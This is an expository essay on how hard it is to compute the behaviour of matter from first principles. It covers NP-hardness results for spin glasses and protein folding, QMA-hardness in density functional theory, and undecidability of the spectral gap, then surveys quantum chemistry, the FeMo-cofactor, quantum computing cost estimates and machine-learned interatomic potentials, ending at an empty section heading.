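Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody had proved this by early December 2026.

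### Spin glasses

Three magnets at the corners of a triangle can each point up or down, and each pair has less energy if its magnets point in opposite directions. If the first magnet points up and the second down, the third has to match one of them. If each opposite pair adds −1 to the energy and each matching pair adds +1, six of the eight possible arrangements have an energy of −1, and the two in which all the magnets match have an energy of 3. The three pairs cannot all be opposite at once, which physicists call frustration, so no arrangement has an energy of −3.

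A spin glass is a material full of such conflicts. One example is copper with a few percent of manganese atoms scattered through it. The manganese atoms act as the magnets, and the distance between two of them determines whether they have less energy when they point the same way or opposite ways. Trying every arrangement of *n* magnets takes 2^*n* trials, or about 10^30 for a hundred magnets.

In *On the computational complexity of Ising spin glass models* (1982), Francisco Barahona showed that the work of finding the lowest energy of a flat grid of magnets grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. Every frustrated square in the grid has an odd number of unsatisfied pairs along its sides, so the unsatisfied pairs form lines that run from one frustrated square to another. We find the lowest energy by joining the frustrated squares two by two so that the total length of the lines is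 as short as possible. Mathematicians have had a fast method for this kind of matching since the 1960s.

The method fails if the grid is in a magnetic field or if the magnets form a three-dimensional lattice. Barahona proved that finding the lowest energy is NP-hard in both cases. The forces between neighbouring magnets are the same as before, so a reasoner could not tell from the forces alone whether the calculation would be easy.

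### Folding on a grid

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and it usually works only when folded into the right shape. In the late 1960s Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not find this shape by trying all the possibilities. If each of 100 links could take three positions, there would be about 5 × 10^47 shapes. Trying them all, at ten trillion a second, would take about 10^27 years.

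Ken Dill devised a simple model of protein folding that American Scientist (1998) describes in detail. Real proteins contain 20 kinds of amino acid, but Dill's chains have only two kinds of bead, H (which repels water) and P (which attracts it). Each bead occupies its own point on a grid. The only force is an attraction between H beads that are neighbours on the grid but not along the chain. The best shape is the one with the most of these contacts.

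Each extra bead multiplies the number of shapes by about 2.6. A chain of 15 beads has 148,752 shapes, not counting rotations and reflections, so a computer can try them all. Trying every shape is infeasible for a chain as long as a real protein, and there is probably no shortcut. In *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (1998), Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues proved that finding the best shape on a flat grid is NP-complete. They took the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, and translated it into a question about how a chain of H and P beads can fold. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved the same for a three-dimensional grid in 1998, and Ron Unger and John Moult had proved it for a related model in 1993.

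These models leave out the sizes and electric charges of the amino acids, the surrounding water and nearly all the ways a real chain can bend. The square grid also adds a constraint that no protein has, because two H beads can touch only if an even number of beads separates them along the chain. A more realistic model might be harder or easier. The chains produced by Crescenzi and colleagues' translation need not resemble anything in a living cell.

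### Electrons

Similar proofs exist for the quantum mechanics of electrons, where the relevant class is QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. A quantum computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a QMA problem if the solution is given as a quantum state. Computer scientists expect that even quantum computers cannot quickly solve the hardest of these problems, which are called QMA-complete.

Density functional theory seems to avoid the difficulty, since it needs only the density of a molecule's electrons, ρ. The lowest energy is

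*E* = min over ρ of ( *V*[ρ] + *F*[ρ] )

where *V* is the energy of that density in the field of the nuclei, and *F* covers the electrons' motion and their repulsion of one another. *F* is the same for every system with a given number of electrons, so somebody who had a quick way to compute it could use it for all of chemistry. Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, proved that computing *F* very accurately is QMA-hard. They considered electrons on a grid with a separately adjustable magnetic field at each point, and showed that a suitable choice of fields can encode any problem in QMA. A fast method for *F* would solve them all.

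The proof assumes that the allowed error shrinks as the number of electrons grows. Schuch and Verstraete point out that chemists can usually tolerate a much larger error and that density functional theory is very successful in practice. They also proved that solving Hartree–Fock, an older approximation, is NP-complete, by translating a spin glass two layers thick into a system of electrons.

Ordinary molecules do not have a different magnetic field at every point. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (O'Gorman, Irani and colleagues, 2021) constructs a hard problem without such fields. Chemists build wave functions from a limited set of orbitals, each describing where a single electron might be, and the paper encodes the hard problem in the orbitals' shapes. But chemists choose orbitals to suit a molecule, and the paper's orbitals do not suit any molecule. The construction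 contains no nuclei, so nothing would keep real electrons in the region that the orbitals cover.

O'Gorman and colleagues leave open whether the problem is still hard with well-chosen orbitals, or when the only outside influence on the electrons comes from nuclei in fixed positions. The second case is the one that matters for deriving chemistry. So Dirac's equations are hard to solve in general, but nobody has proved that they are hard to solve for the molecules that exist.

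### A question with no general method

At least one question about matter is impossible for a computer to answer correctly in every case. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, considered an infinite flat grid of quantum particles that all interact with their neighbours in the same way. The spectral gap is the difference between the system's lowest possible energy and the next lowest. Whether there is a gap affects much of a material's behaviour at low temperatures, and the gap closes when the material changes from one quantum phase to another. Cubitt and colleagues proved that no program can take a description of the interactions and always determine correctly whether there is a gap.

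The proof translates the halting problem into a question about energy. For any program, it constructs interactions whose lowest-energy state contains a record of the whole run, with all the steps in superposition. Reaching the final step adds a little energy. In a single run, this added energy would shrink toward zero as the run got longer, so the proof combines the record with a pattern of tiles that never repeats but contains squares of ever larger sizes. A copy of the program runs along one edge of each square. If the program halts, every square with enough room for the run adds a small amount of energy, and the total grows with the area of the grid. The last part of the construction turns this into a gap of at least 1 if the program halts and no gap if it runs for ever. Anyone who could always determine the gap could therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

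This result holds whether or not P equals NP, but it requires an infinite grid. Every real crystal is finite, so a reasoner with enough computing power could calculate its gap directly. The result rules out a reliable way to predict a large crystal's gap from smaller crystals. Some of these models look gapless at every size below a threshold, where a gap suddenly appears. No program can compute that threshold in every case.

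Cubitt and colleagues call their models highly artificial, and did not know whether the result would survive small changes to the interactions. It doesn't survive them in a later version, in which the particles form a line. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, examined how that construction uses special marker particles to divide the line into segments. The energy of each marker exactly cancels part of the energy of a segment, leaving a bonus that shrinks extremely fast as the segments get longer.

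If we add any fixed amount of energy to each marker, however tiny, it outweighs the bonus in all segments beyond a critical length. A computer can then determine in finite time whether there is a gap, by checking systems up to that length. No real chain of atoms has energies that cancel exactly, so the one-dimensional result doesn't prevent us from predicting how a real chain behaves. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia think the two-dimensional result may be less sensitive to small changes in energy, because the tile pattern is more rigid than a single finely balanced term.

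### Soap films and glass

Matter seems to find its lowest energy, even though finding it is hard for computers. In their 2004 paper *P=NP*, Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor assumed that matter does find it. They considered the NP-hard problem of joining points with the shortest possible network, which is the road problem from earlier. If we put pegs between two glass plates and dip them in soapy water, a film forms that joins the pegs, and a shorter film has less energy. They argued that an ordinary computer can simulate soap without an exponential slowdown, so P must equal NP.

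The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tested this using two glass plates with copper rods as pegs. He reports in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) that the soap film usually, but not always, formed the shortest network with three or four pegs, and did worse with more. Dipping the same pegs again could produce a different network. Some networks had triangular bubbles, which a shortest network never has, and some missed a peg.

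We can see why with four pegs at the corners of a rectangle 10 centimetres by 12. The shortest network has two junctions joined by a line parallel to the long sides, and is about 29.3 centimetres long. If the joining line runs parallel to the short sides instead, the total is about 30.8 centimetres. To get from this second shape to the first, a soap film would have to stretch to about 31.2 centimetres, with all four arms meeting in the centre, before it could shrink again. Every small change makes the film longer, so it stays in the second shape. Aaronson compares this to a rock in a mountain crevice, which does not roll uphill to reach the valley.

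Glass is stuck in a similar way. The atoms in a window would have less energy as a crystal, but the molten glass cooled before they could form one, and at room temperature they will not do so in any reasonable time. Spin glasses also settle into one of many arrangements above the minimum energy when they are cooled, a different one each time.

Bringsjord and Taylor's argument is more useful in reverse. If matter always reached its lowest energy quickly, we could solve NP-hard problems quickly by simulating the matter. Such a method almost certainly doesn't exist, so matter does not always reach its lowest energy quickly. Aaronson suggests that the hardness of NP-complete problems might one day have the same standing in physics as the second law of thermodynamics, which physicists use to reject proposals for perpetual motion machines without looking for the flaw in each.

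To predict a piece of glass, a reasoner therefore has to calculate what the atoms do as they cool, including where they get stuck, but does not have to solve the NP-hard problem of finding their lowest energy. The calculation may still be huge, and it requires information about how the glass cooled, which the lowest energy does not depend on.

As far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer needs exponential time to simulate some quantum systems, so matter may well do things that ordinary computers cannot reproduce quickly. A quantum computer could reproduce them quickly, but it is not known to solve NP-hard problems quickly either. Aaronson explains that a quantum computer searching 2^*n* possibilities without using any structure in the problem needs at least about 2^(*n*/2) steps. For a hundred magnets, that reduces about 10^30 steps to about 10^15, but the number of steps still grows exponentially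 with the number of magnets.

### Worst cases and natural cases

A proof that a problem is NP-hard shows that, if P and NP differ, every method will be slow on some cases, but these worst cases might be very unusual. According to *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017), work published in 1991 found that typical cases of many NP-complete problems are easy, and that the hard ones cluster around a critical value of some quantity. For example, the difficult puzzles are those with an intermediate number of constraints. With few constraints, almost any attempt will succeed, and with very many, a contradiction soon turns up.

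Natural proteins are far from typical of amino acid chains, because natural selection has been choosing them for billions of years. *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* concludes from theory and experiment that only a small fraction of amino acid sequences fold reliably to a single structure. Even in Dill's model, just 955 of the 16,384 possible chains of 14 beads have a single best shape. An organism whose proteins folded unpredictably would be at a disadvantage, so evolution tended to keep sequences that don't get stuck while folding. Aaronson expects that a protein designed to encode a hard puzzle would have no particular reason to fold as quickly or reliably as a natural one.

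Natural proteins don't always fold perfectly either. Some need help from other molecules, called chaperones, and some fold wrongly and get broken down. Prions, which cause mad cow disease, are proteins stuck in a harmful shape. According to American Scientist, the working shape of some proteins may not be the one with the lowest energy, since the shape only has to last long enough for the protein to do its job.

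The lattice proofs are therefore poor evidence that a reasoner could not predict the proteins in our bodies. AlphaFold, a learned model, already predicts the shapes of many of them. A reasoner that started from physics alone would also have to work out what kinds of sequences organisms use, but it could limit its search to sequences that fold easily, which evolution also favored.

### Peaks that evolution cannot reach

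Evolution may face a hard problem. Biologists often picture evolution as a climb through a fitness landscape, in which each possible genome has a height (how well an organism with that genome reproduces) and neighbouring genomes differ at one place. A population moves uphill by mutation and selection until it reaches a local peak, where any single mutation would lower fitness. Biologists commonly assume that populations reach a peak fairly quickly.

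Kaznatcheev (2013) showed in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* that evolution need not reach a fitness peak quickly. He used a standard model with *N* genes, in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on itself and *K* others. If *K* is 0, the genes are independent, and improving them one at a time reaches the peak in at most *N* steps. If *K* is 2 or more, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. If such a path had 2^50 steps, bacteria taking one step per 20-minute generation would need about 43 billion years to reach the peak.

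This is a stronger failure than the soap film's, because the film at least settles in a local minimum, while the population keeps climbing and never reaches any peak. Kaznatcheev proved that no other evolutionary process, including those that sometimes go downhill or jump, can quickly find a local peak on every landscape with *K* = 2, assuming that some problems of this type (finding a solution that no small change improves) have no polynomial-time method.

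Kaznatcheev developed the idea in a 2019 paper in the journal *Genetics*. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* reports that on his hard landscapes the advantage of new mutations declines slowly, which is consistent with long-running evolution experiments. In the best known of these, Richard Lenski's laboratory has grown *E. coli* bacteria in the same conditions since 1988. Their fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations. This fits Kaznatcheev's account, but it would also fit an easy landscape with a great many small improvements.

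*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) estimates how long a population takes to find a sequence with a new function. On many fitness landscapes, the time grows exponentially with the sequence's length, even when selection favours the right direction over a wide area.

Kaznatcheev's proof also concerns worst cases. It shows that hard landscapes exist in the model, but nobody knows how common they are in nature. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) also notes that treating fitness as a single number is an idealisation, because fitness can depend on what other organisms are doing. A landscape that keeps changing might prevent a population from reaching a peak even if each version were easy to climb.

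If organisms sat on fitness peaks, a reasoner could hope to skip much of their evolutionary history. It could calculate which designs no small change would improve, and expect to find living things among them. On a hard landscape this would fail, because the peaks would be too hard to calculate and the organisms would not be on them. Their positions would depend on where they had started and how long they had been evolving.

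## How much chemistry can be calculated from first principles?

Nobody has proved that real molecules are hard to calculate, so we have to judge by what chemists have managed to calculate so far. In a 1929 paper on atoms with many electrons, Dirac followed his remark about the laws of chemistry by recommending approximate methods that would explain the main features of such atoms without too much computation. Chemists have been developing these methods ever since.

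Dirac wrote in the same paper that relativity would not matter for ordinary chemistry, but it does matter for heavy atoms, whose inner electrons move at a large fraction of the speed of light. Rajeev Ahuja and colleagues calculated in 2011 that relativity accounts for about 1.7 of the 2.1 volts in each cell of a car's lead-acid battery. This error hardly weakens Dirac's main point that the necessary laws were known, since he had published a relativistic equation for the electron in 1928.

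### The exponential wall

Kohn estimated that describing a wave function for *N* electrons takes *p*^(3*N*) numbers. On a grid, *p* is the number of points in each direction. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons together, so even a coarse grid with 10 points in each direction needs 10^84 numbers, about 10,000 times the number of protons and neutrons in the accessible universe.

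Many of these numbers are redundant. Swapping two electrons of the same spin only changes the sign of the wave function, so with 14 electrons of each spin, about 10^62 numbers remain. Even at one number per atom, storing them would take the atoms of about 100,000 suns.

Chemists save much more by using a few dozen well-chosen orbitals instead of the grid. Each way of placing the electrons in the orbitals is called a determinant. An exact calculation finds the lowest-energy mixture of all possible determinants, although the result is exact only for the chosen orbitals.

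Loos, Damour and colleagues discuss an exact calculation for propane in *Go Green* (2024), with 26 electrons in 23 orbitals, about the smallest sensible set. The 13 electrons of each spin can be placed in 1,144,066 ways, which gives 1.3 trillion arrangements of all the electrons, called determinants. The largest exact calculation reported so far is for a single magnesium atom. In *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction* (2025), Shayit, Liao and colleagues placed its 12 electrons in 100 orbitals that hold one electron each. This gave 10^15 determinants and took 8.6 hours on 1,500 nodes of a supercomputer. Aluminium has one more electron and, with the same number of orbitals, would have nearly seven times as many determinants.

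### When most of the wave function doesn't matter

Chemists usually aim for "chemical accuracy", an error of at most one kilocalorie per mole (1.6 millihartrees). If the energy barrier to a reaction is wrong by this much, the predicted speed at room temperature is wrong by a factor of about five. An error of ten kilocalories per mole makes it wrong by a factor of about 20 million.

A tiny fraction of the determinants is often enough to reach chemical accuracy. In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) studied a ruthenium catalyst with 100 electrons in 100 orbitals, which has about 10^58 determinants. They kept 10.4 million and estimated that including the rest would change the energy by only 1.4 millihartrees. The calculation took the equivalent of 30 days on one processor core.

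A cluster of four iron and four sulphur atoms, with 54 electrons in 36 orbitals, has only about 10^16 determinants. But when Koh and colleagues used the same method with 75 million of them, the estimated correction was still 29 millihartrees. Starting from a better-chosen set of determinants brought it within chemical accuracy. The number of electrons is therefore a poor guide to how difficult a calculation will be.

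The ruthenium catalyst is easier because a single determinant makes up more than four fifths of its wave function. Chemists call electrons strongly correlated when no single determinant comes close to describing them. A simple example is a hydrogen molecule whose atoms are pulled far apart. A single determinant puts both electrons in an orbital shared between the two atoms, so they have a 50 percent chance of being on the same atom, however far apart the atoms are. In reality, each atom keeps one electron. Two determinants are enough to describe this, but a cluster with many unpaired electrons can need a great many.

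### A ladder of approximations

Chemists can choose from several approximate methods. The table shows how the computation each one requires grows with the number of electrons, *N*, and gives rough errors for materials that suit each method.

| Method | Growth of cost | Cost of doubling the size | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | exponential | roughly squares the cost | none, for the chosen orbitals |
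| Coupled cluster, CCSD(T) | *N*^7 | 128 times | about 1 kilocalorie per mole |
| Perturbation theory, MP2 | *N*^5 | 32 times | several kilocalories per mole |
| GW | *N*^4 | 16 times | 5 to 15 percent of a band gap |
| Density functional theory | *N*^3 | 8 times | 2 to 10 kilocalories per mole |

Coupled cluster theory starts from Hartree–Fock, in which each electron responds only to the average position of the others. If Φ is the Hartree–Fock determinant, the improved wave function is

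ψ = e^*T* Φ = (1 + *T* + *T*²/2 + …) Φ

where *T* moves electrons into empty orbitals. If *T* moves them in pairs, the term *T*²/2 describes two pairs that move independently at the same time, so chemists do not have to list such combinations separately. CCSD(T), the most popular version, includes single electrons and pairs in full and estimates the effect of triples. It works very well for ordinary molecules but can fail badly when Φ is a poor starting point, as it is for a stretched hydrogen molecule.

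Density functional theory avoids the joint wave function. In 1965 Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham replaced the real electrons with imaginary ones that do not repel one another but have the same density. Each imaginary electron has its own wave function, so our unit of salt needs 28 × 10^3 = 28,000 numbers instead of 10^84. A single term, called exchange and correlation, corrects for everything the replacement leaves out. Nobody has a practical exact formula for this term, so chemists use approximations, some of which are now neural networks.

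The simplest approximation is the local density approximation, or LDA. At each point it uses the energy that electrons would have if they were spread evenly through space at the density found there. Physicists have calculated this energy from quantum mechanics, so LDA needs no measurements of molecules. Some other approximations do need measurements. The popular B3LYP, for example, contains three numbers fitted to measured energies, so calculations with it are not derivations from physics alone. Even when an approximation contains no fitted numbers, chemists usually decide whether to trust it by comparing its results with experiments.

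### The example of band gaps

A band gap is a range of energies that no electron in a material can have. Its width determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. LDA gives silicon a gap of about 0.5 electronvolts, less than half the measured 1.17. It gives germanium, the semiconductor in the first transistor, no gap. These errors arise because density functional theory is designed to find a material's total energy, while the gap depends on the energy needed to add or remove an electron.

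GW is designed for this problem. It calculates how an added electron moves (G) while the surrounding electrons shift and weaken its repulsion (W). To estimate the computing time, suppose a supercomputer takes one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 electrons and each step takes the same time in both methods.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
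| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

So a calculation can be impractical even though its cost grows only polynomially.

The extra computation does not always improve accuracy much. In 2025, Max Großmann and colleagues compared band gaps calculated with several versions of GW against measured ones. A common version that needs relatively little computation was only slightly better than the best density functionals. A more consistent version overestimated the gaps by about 15 percent. A further correction removed this error and made the results accurate enough to identify doubtful measurements. But the researchers needed a large set of measured gaps to learn which version to trust.

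### Calculations with millions of electrons

Distant parts of a large molecule barely affect each other, so chemists can calculate the molecule in pieces. If the computation a method needs grows as *N*^5, where *N* is the size of the molecule, a molecule made of 1,000 similar fragments needs 10^15 times as much computation as one fragment. Calculating each fragment separately and then correcting for 10,000 pairs of neighbours needs only about 321,000 times as much, since each pair takes 32 times the computation of a single fragment.

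*Breaking the Million-Electron and 1 EFLOP/s Barriers* describes a simulation of this kind, in which Giuseppe Barca's team combined fragments with MP2. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Game Changing Quantum Chemistry Calculations on Frontier Earn Gordon Bell Prize* (2024), the simulation included more than two million electrons and used 9,400 nodes of the Frontier supercomputer. For proteins with thousands of electrons, each time step took 1 to 5 seconds. A step in such simulations covers about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), so even at one second per step, simulating a nanosecond of motion would take more than 11 days.

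Which simulation counts as the largest depends on the approximation. *Breaking the Exascale Barrier for the Electronic Structure Problem* (2022) reports a calculation for 83 million atoms of coronavirus spike proteins in water that used a simpler method. None of these simulations solved the full equations for all the electrons together.

### The iron–molybdenum cofactor

Soil bacteria use the enzyme nitrogenase to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which much of life depends on. The reaction takes place at the iron–molybdenum cofactor, or FeMo-co, a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum, nine sulphur and one carbon. In 2017 Markus Reiher and colleagues proposed FeMo-co as a problem for quantum computers, and it has been the standard test case since.

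Their model had 54 orbitals and turned out to be easy to solve. Garnet Chan of Caltech recalls in Quantum Frontiers' *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* (2026) that his group solved it in a few hours on a laptop. The real cluster is difficult because it has unpaired electrons, but the model's lowest-energy state had none. Chan's group therefore proposed a better model in 2019, with 113 electrons in 76 orbitals and about 4 × 10^35 determinants.

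In January 2026 the group reported in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) that it had solved this model too, on ordinary computers. The group realised that the cluster has many competing states, each of which is fairly simple. Each iron atom acts as a small magnet, and there are 35 ways to point the magnets up or down that give the right total. Each of these can be combined with 18 ways to distribute the electric charge and 125 ways to choose orbitals for the extra electrons, which gives 78,750 starting points. The group ranked these with a method that needs little computing time, passed the best 840 to coupled cluster theory, and kept three for the calculations that need the most.

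They also used the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), which stores a wave function as a chain of linked tables. Larger tables can describe more entanglement between orbitals. The accuracy of coupled cluster theory depends instead on the quality of the starting determinant, so the two methods tend to have errors for different reasons. Extrapolating the results of each method gave energies of −22,140.4111 and −22,140.4101 hartrees, which differ by only about 0.6 kilocalories per mole.

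This is good evidence, but it does not guarantee that the answer is within chemical accuracy. No formal theory bounds the error of the extrapolations, and the lowest energy the DMRG calculation reached directly was 8.8 kilocalories per mole above the estimate. Zhai and colleagues also could not tell which of the three states has the lowest energy, because their energies are too close together.

A second classical solution followed in November. Swayne (2026) reports in *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize* that it ran on some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Koh and colleagues report that the calculation took 1.75 hours.

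### Would quantum computers do better?

A quantum computer can store the state of the 76-orbital model in 152 qubits, two for each orbital, because an orbital can hold two electrons of opposite spin. To find the energy, we prepare a guess at the electrons' state and simulate how it would change over time in the molecule. The phase of each energy state changes at a rate proportional to its energy, so we can calculate the energy by measuring the phase.

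Real qubits are prone to errors, and correcting them takes many physical qubits for each reliable one. Estimates of the resources needed have fallen quickly. *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025) reports that the number of resource-intensive operations needed for the 54-orbital model fell from about 10^15 to 340 million. *A Denser Planar Surface Code* (Low, Huggins and colleagues, 2026) then reduced the estimated number of physical qubits. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues, 2026) reduced it further by assuming "cat qubits", which are designed to suppress one of the two main types of error.

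| Estimate | Orbitals | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and colleagues, smallest machine | 54 | 89,000 | under a month |
| Low and colleagues, faster machine | 54 | 1.1 million | 1.1 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | 54 | 6,808 | 23.6 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | 76 | 7,462 | 3.3 days |
| Koh and colleagues | 76 | 15.7 million | 1.4 days |

The figures for cat qubits assume that the suppressed errors almost never occur. With a less demanding assumption, Kroell and colleagues estimate about 12,100 qubits for the smaller model.

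Today's quantum computers are far from this. Cleveland Clinic, RIKEN and IBM (2026) used quantum processors in a simulation of a protein system with 12,635 atoms. PostQuantum reports that the simulation used at most 94 qubits at a time and that ordinary supercomputers did most of the computation.

Even a large quantum computer needs a good initial guess at a molecule's lowest-energy state, because the chance of measuring the lowest energy equals the squared overlap between the guess and the true state. If a molecule had 100 independent parts and the guess had a squared overlap of 0.9 for each, the overall chance would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Chan argues that quantum computers would have an exponential advantage only if good guesses were easy to find but exponentially hard for an ordinary computer to improve. He sees no convincing evidence that chemistry contains such problems. FeMo-co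 also has more transition metal atoms than any other enzyme cofactor, so biochemistry does not contain an endless series of larger clusters.

Smaller advantages would still be useful. Given a suitable guess, a quantum computer calculates an energy with a known error, which the classical extrapolations do not. But the quantum calculation might cost more. Koh and colleagues compared the costs for seven test problems, assuming that a large quantum computer could be rented for $7,000 an hour. The classical calculation was cheaper for six of them, and either method could be cheaper for the seventh, FeMo-co.

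### What chemists can derive without a laboratory

Physics alone is enough to calculate the properties of small molecules very accurately. In 2019 Mariusz Puchalski and colleagues calculated the energy needed to split a hydrogen molecule into two atoms, and the result agreed with the latest measurement to within one part in a billion. Calculations have also corrected experiments. Gerhard Herzberg had concluded from the spectrum of methylene, a carbon atom with two hydrogens, that its three atoms lie in a straight line. Charles Bender and Henry Schaefer calculated in 1970 that the molecule is bent at about 135 degrees, and new experiments soon confirmed that it is bent.

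Approximate methods can sometimes predict new materials as well. In 2017 Hanyu Liu and colleagues used density functional theory to predict that a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen, squeezed to about two million atmospheres, would superconduct at 274 to 286 kelvin. Experimenters then made the compound and found superconductivity at about 250 to 260 kelvin. Liu's team predicted superconductivity in this material before it was observed, whereas the physicists who first explained superconductivity did so after experiments had revealed it. But Liu's team already knew that superconductors exist and had a theory of how they work.

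For larger or strongly correlated molecules, errors are harder to notice. Koh and colleagues found that published DMRG energies for two models of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs, were too high by 14 and 20 kilocalories per mole. The calculations had got stuck above the lowest energy, as Aaronson's soap films did. In one repeat, the energy changed by less than a ten-billionth of a hartree between rounds while it was still 22 millihartrees (about 14 kilocalories per mole) too high.

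Finding this mistake required no experiment. The energy of any trial wave function is at least as high as the true lowest energy, so the lower of two results is always closer to it. A reasoner without a laboratory could therefore improve its answers by comparing many calculations. But this rule cannot show how much lower the true energy is, and it does not apply to methods such as density functional theory, whose approximations can give an energy below the true one. For FeMo-co, different density functionals give different lowest-energy states.

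Chan's group also took the positions of FeMo-co's atoms from X-ray measurements of the enzyme, and its charge and total spin from other experiments, so they did not derive it from physics alone. A reasoner that had never seen nitrogenase would have to think of this cluster among a vast number of possible ones, then work out what the cluster does, which chemists still do not fully know. The leading proposal for how it makes ammonia has eight steps, and nobody has proved it.

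## Do machine-learned models of atoms escape the cost?

To simulate how molecules move, chemists must recalculate the force on every atom after each tiny movement. A nanosecond of motion takes about a million such calculations. Most of them resemble earlier ones, because a hydrogen atom in one drop of water behaves much like a hydrogen atom in the next. Learned potentials are machine-learning models that use this resemblance to predict the energies of atoms, and the forces on them, after training on many calculated examples.

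### How a learned potential works

Chemists first choose many small arrangements of atoms. For each one they calculate the energy and the force on every atom, usually with density functional theory (DFT). They then train a neural network that treats the total energy as a sum of contributions from the *n* atoms:

*E* = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_*n*

Each contribution depends on which elements surround that atom and where they are. The force on an atom is the rate at which *E* falls as the atom moves, so the same network supplies the forces. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its energies and forces are close to the calculated ones.

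To simulate a larger system, a computer evaluates the network for every atom, moves each atom slightly according to Newton's laws, and repeats. Because every atom has a limited number of neighbours, doubling the number of atoms doubles the work, rather than multiplying it by eight as in standard DFT.

*Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals* (2026) compares density functional theory (DFT) with five learned potentials on a crystal fragment of 149 atoms. One simulation step took about 20 seconds with DFT and between 6 and 65 milliseconds with the learned potentials, depending on the potential. If the DFT time grew as the cube of the number of atoms, a single step for 100,000 atoms would take about 190 years. A universal model from Meta takes about ten seconds for a step of that size on one graphics processor (GPU).

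Like calculating a molecule in pieces, this method relies on distant atoms barely affecting one another, which Kohn called nearsightedness. A network can therefore learn from small pieces of matter and apply what it learned to large ones. Jörg Behler and Michele Parrinello published an early neural network of this kind in 2007. For years, chemists had to train a new network for almost every substance.

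### Universal models

Recent models cover most of the periodic table, and most of the computation goes into producing their training data. Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025) describe Meta's collection of more than 140 million DFT calculations in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*. The collection covers 83 elements and systems of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took 6.6 billion core-hours, or about 750,000 years on a single processor core.

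In *UMA*, Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025) combined OMol25 with four other datasets to get nearly 500 million arrangements of molecules, crystals and surfaces. They estimated that the main stage of training would take about 10^22 arithmetic operations, which an exascale computer could perform in about three hours. The medium-sized UMA model has 1.4 billion parameters. Before a simulation starts, it blends these into a set of about 50 million that suits the elements present, so the model's full size does not slow down each step.

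A newer small version, UMA-S-1.2, was tested on molecules whose chemical formulas were absent from the training data. Its average energy error was 0.62 kilocalories per mole for neutral organic molecules and 2.51 for metal complexes. Chemical accuracy is 1 kilocalorie per mole. Both errors measure disagreement with DFT, which has errors of its own.

*Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes how other developers also used supercomputers to train models on the scale of a billion parameters. But more training data does not always make a model better. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on 400,000 carefully chosen arrangements of atoms matched or beat models trained on a dataset 250 times as large.

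Other developers have concentrated on speed. The fastest model in *Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials* (2026) simulates diamond and copper faster than a classical potential, a simpler formula with parameters that people fitted by hand. The paper also reports a simulation of 2.048 billion atoms on 1,024 GPUs.

### Learning a better density functional

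A learned potential that imitates DFT also reproduces its errors. Microsoft's Skala, a neural network for the exchange and correlation term, is designed to reduce those errors. Luise, Huang and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 energy differences from more accurate wave-function calculations (*Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, 2025). Skala has only 385,217 parameters, because the rest of DFT already accounts for most of the energy.

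On a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical problems, Skala's weighted average error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole. The functional that Meta used for OMol25 has an error of 3.23 and requires a type of calculation that takes more computing. Skala's advantage is clearest for the lighter, non-metallic elements that make up most of living matter. Its training included very little about transition metals.

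Luise and colleagues describe a "cascade of accuracy transfer". Computationally demanding wave-function methods handle small molecules and provide the training data for Skala. DFT with Skala can then handle larger molecules and provide the training data for learned potentials, which can simulate larger systems still. A reasoner with no laboratory could do the same, and would need the wave-function methods only for small molecules.

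The cascade does not remove the exponential wall. It works when accurate calculations are possible for small pieces and the pieces behave similarly in larger systems. Strongly correlated molecules are difficult at the first stage, because nobody can yet produce much accurate training data for them. A learned potential could match DFT perfectly and still be wrong about a cluster like FeMo-co, where density functionals disagree.

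### Where learned potentials fail

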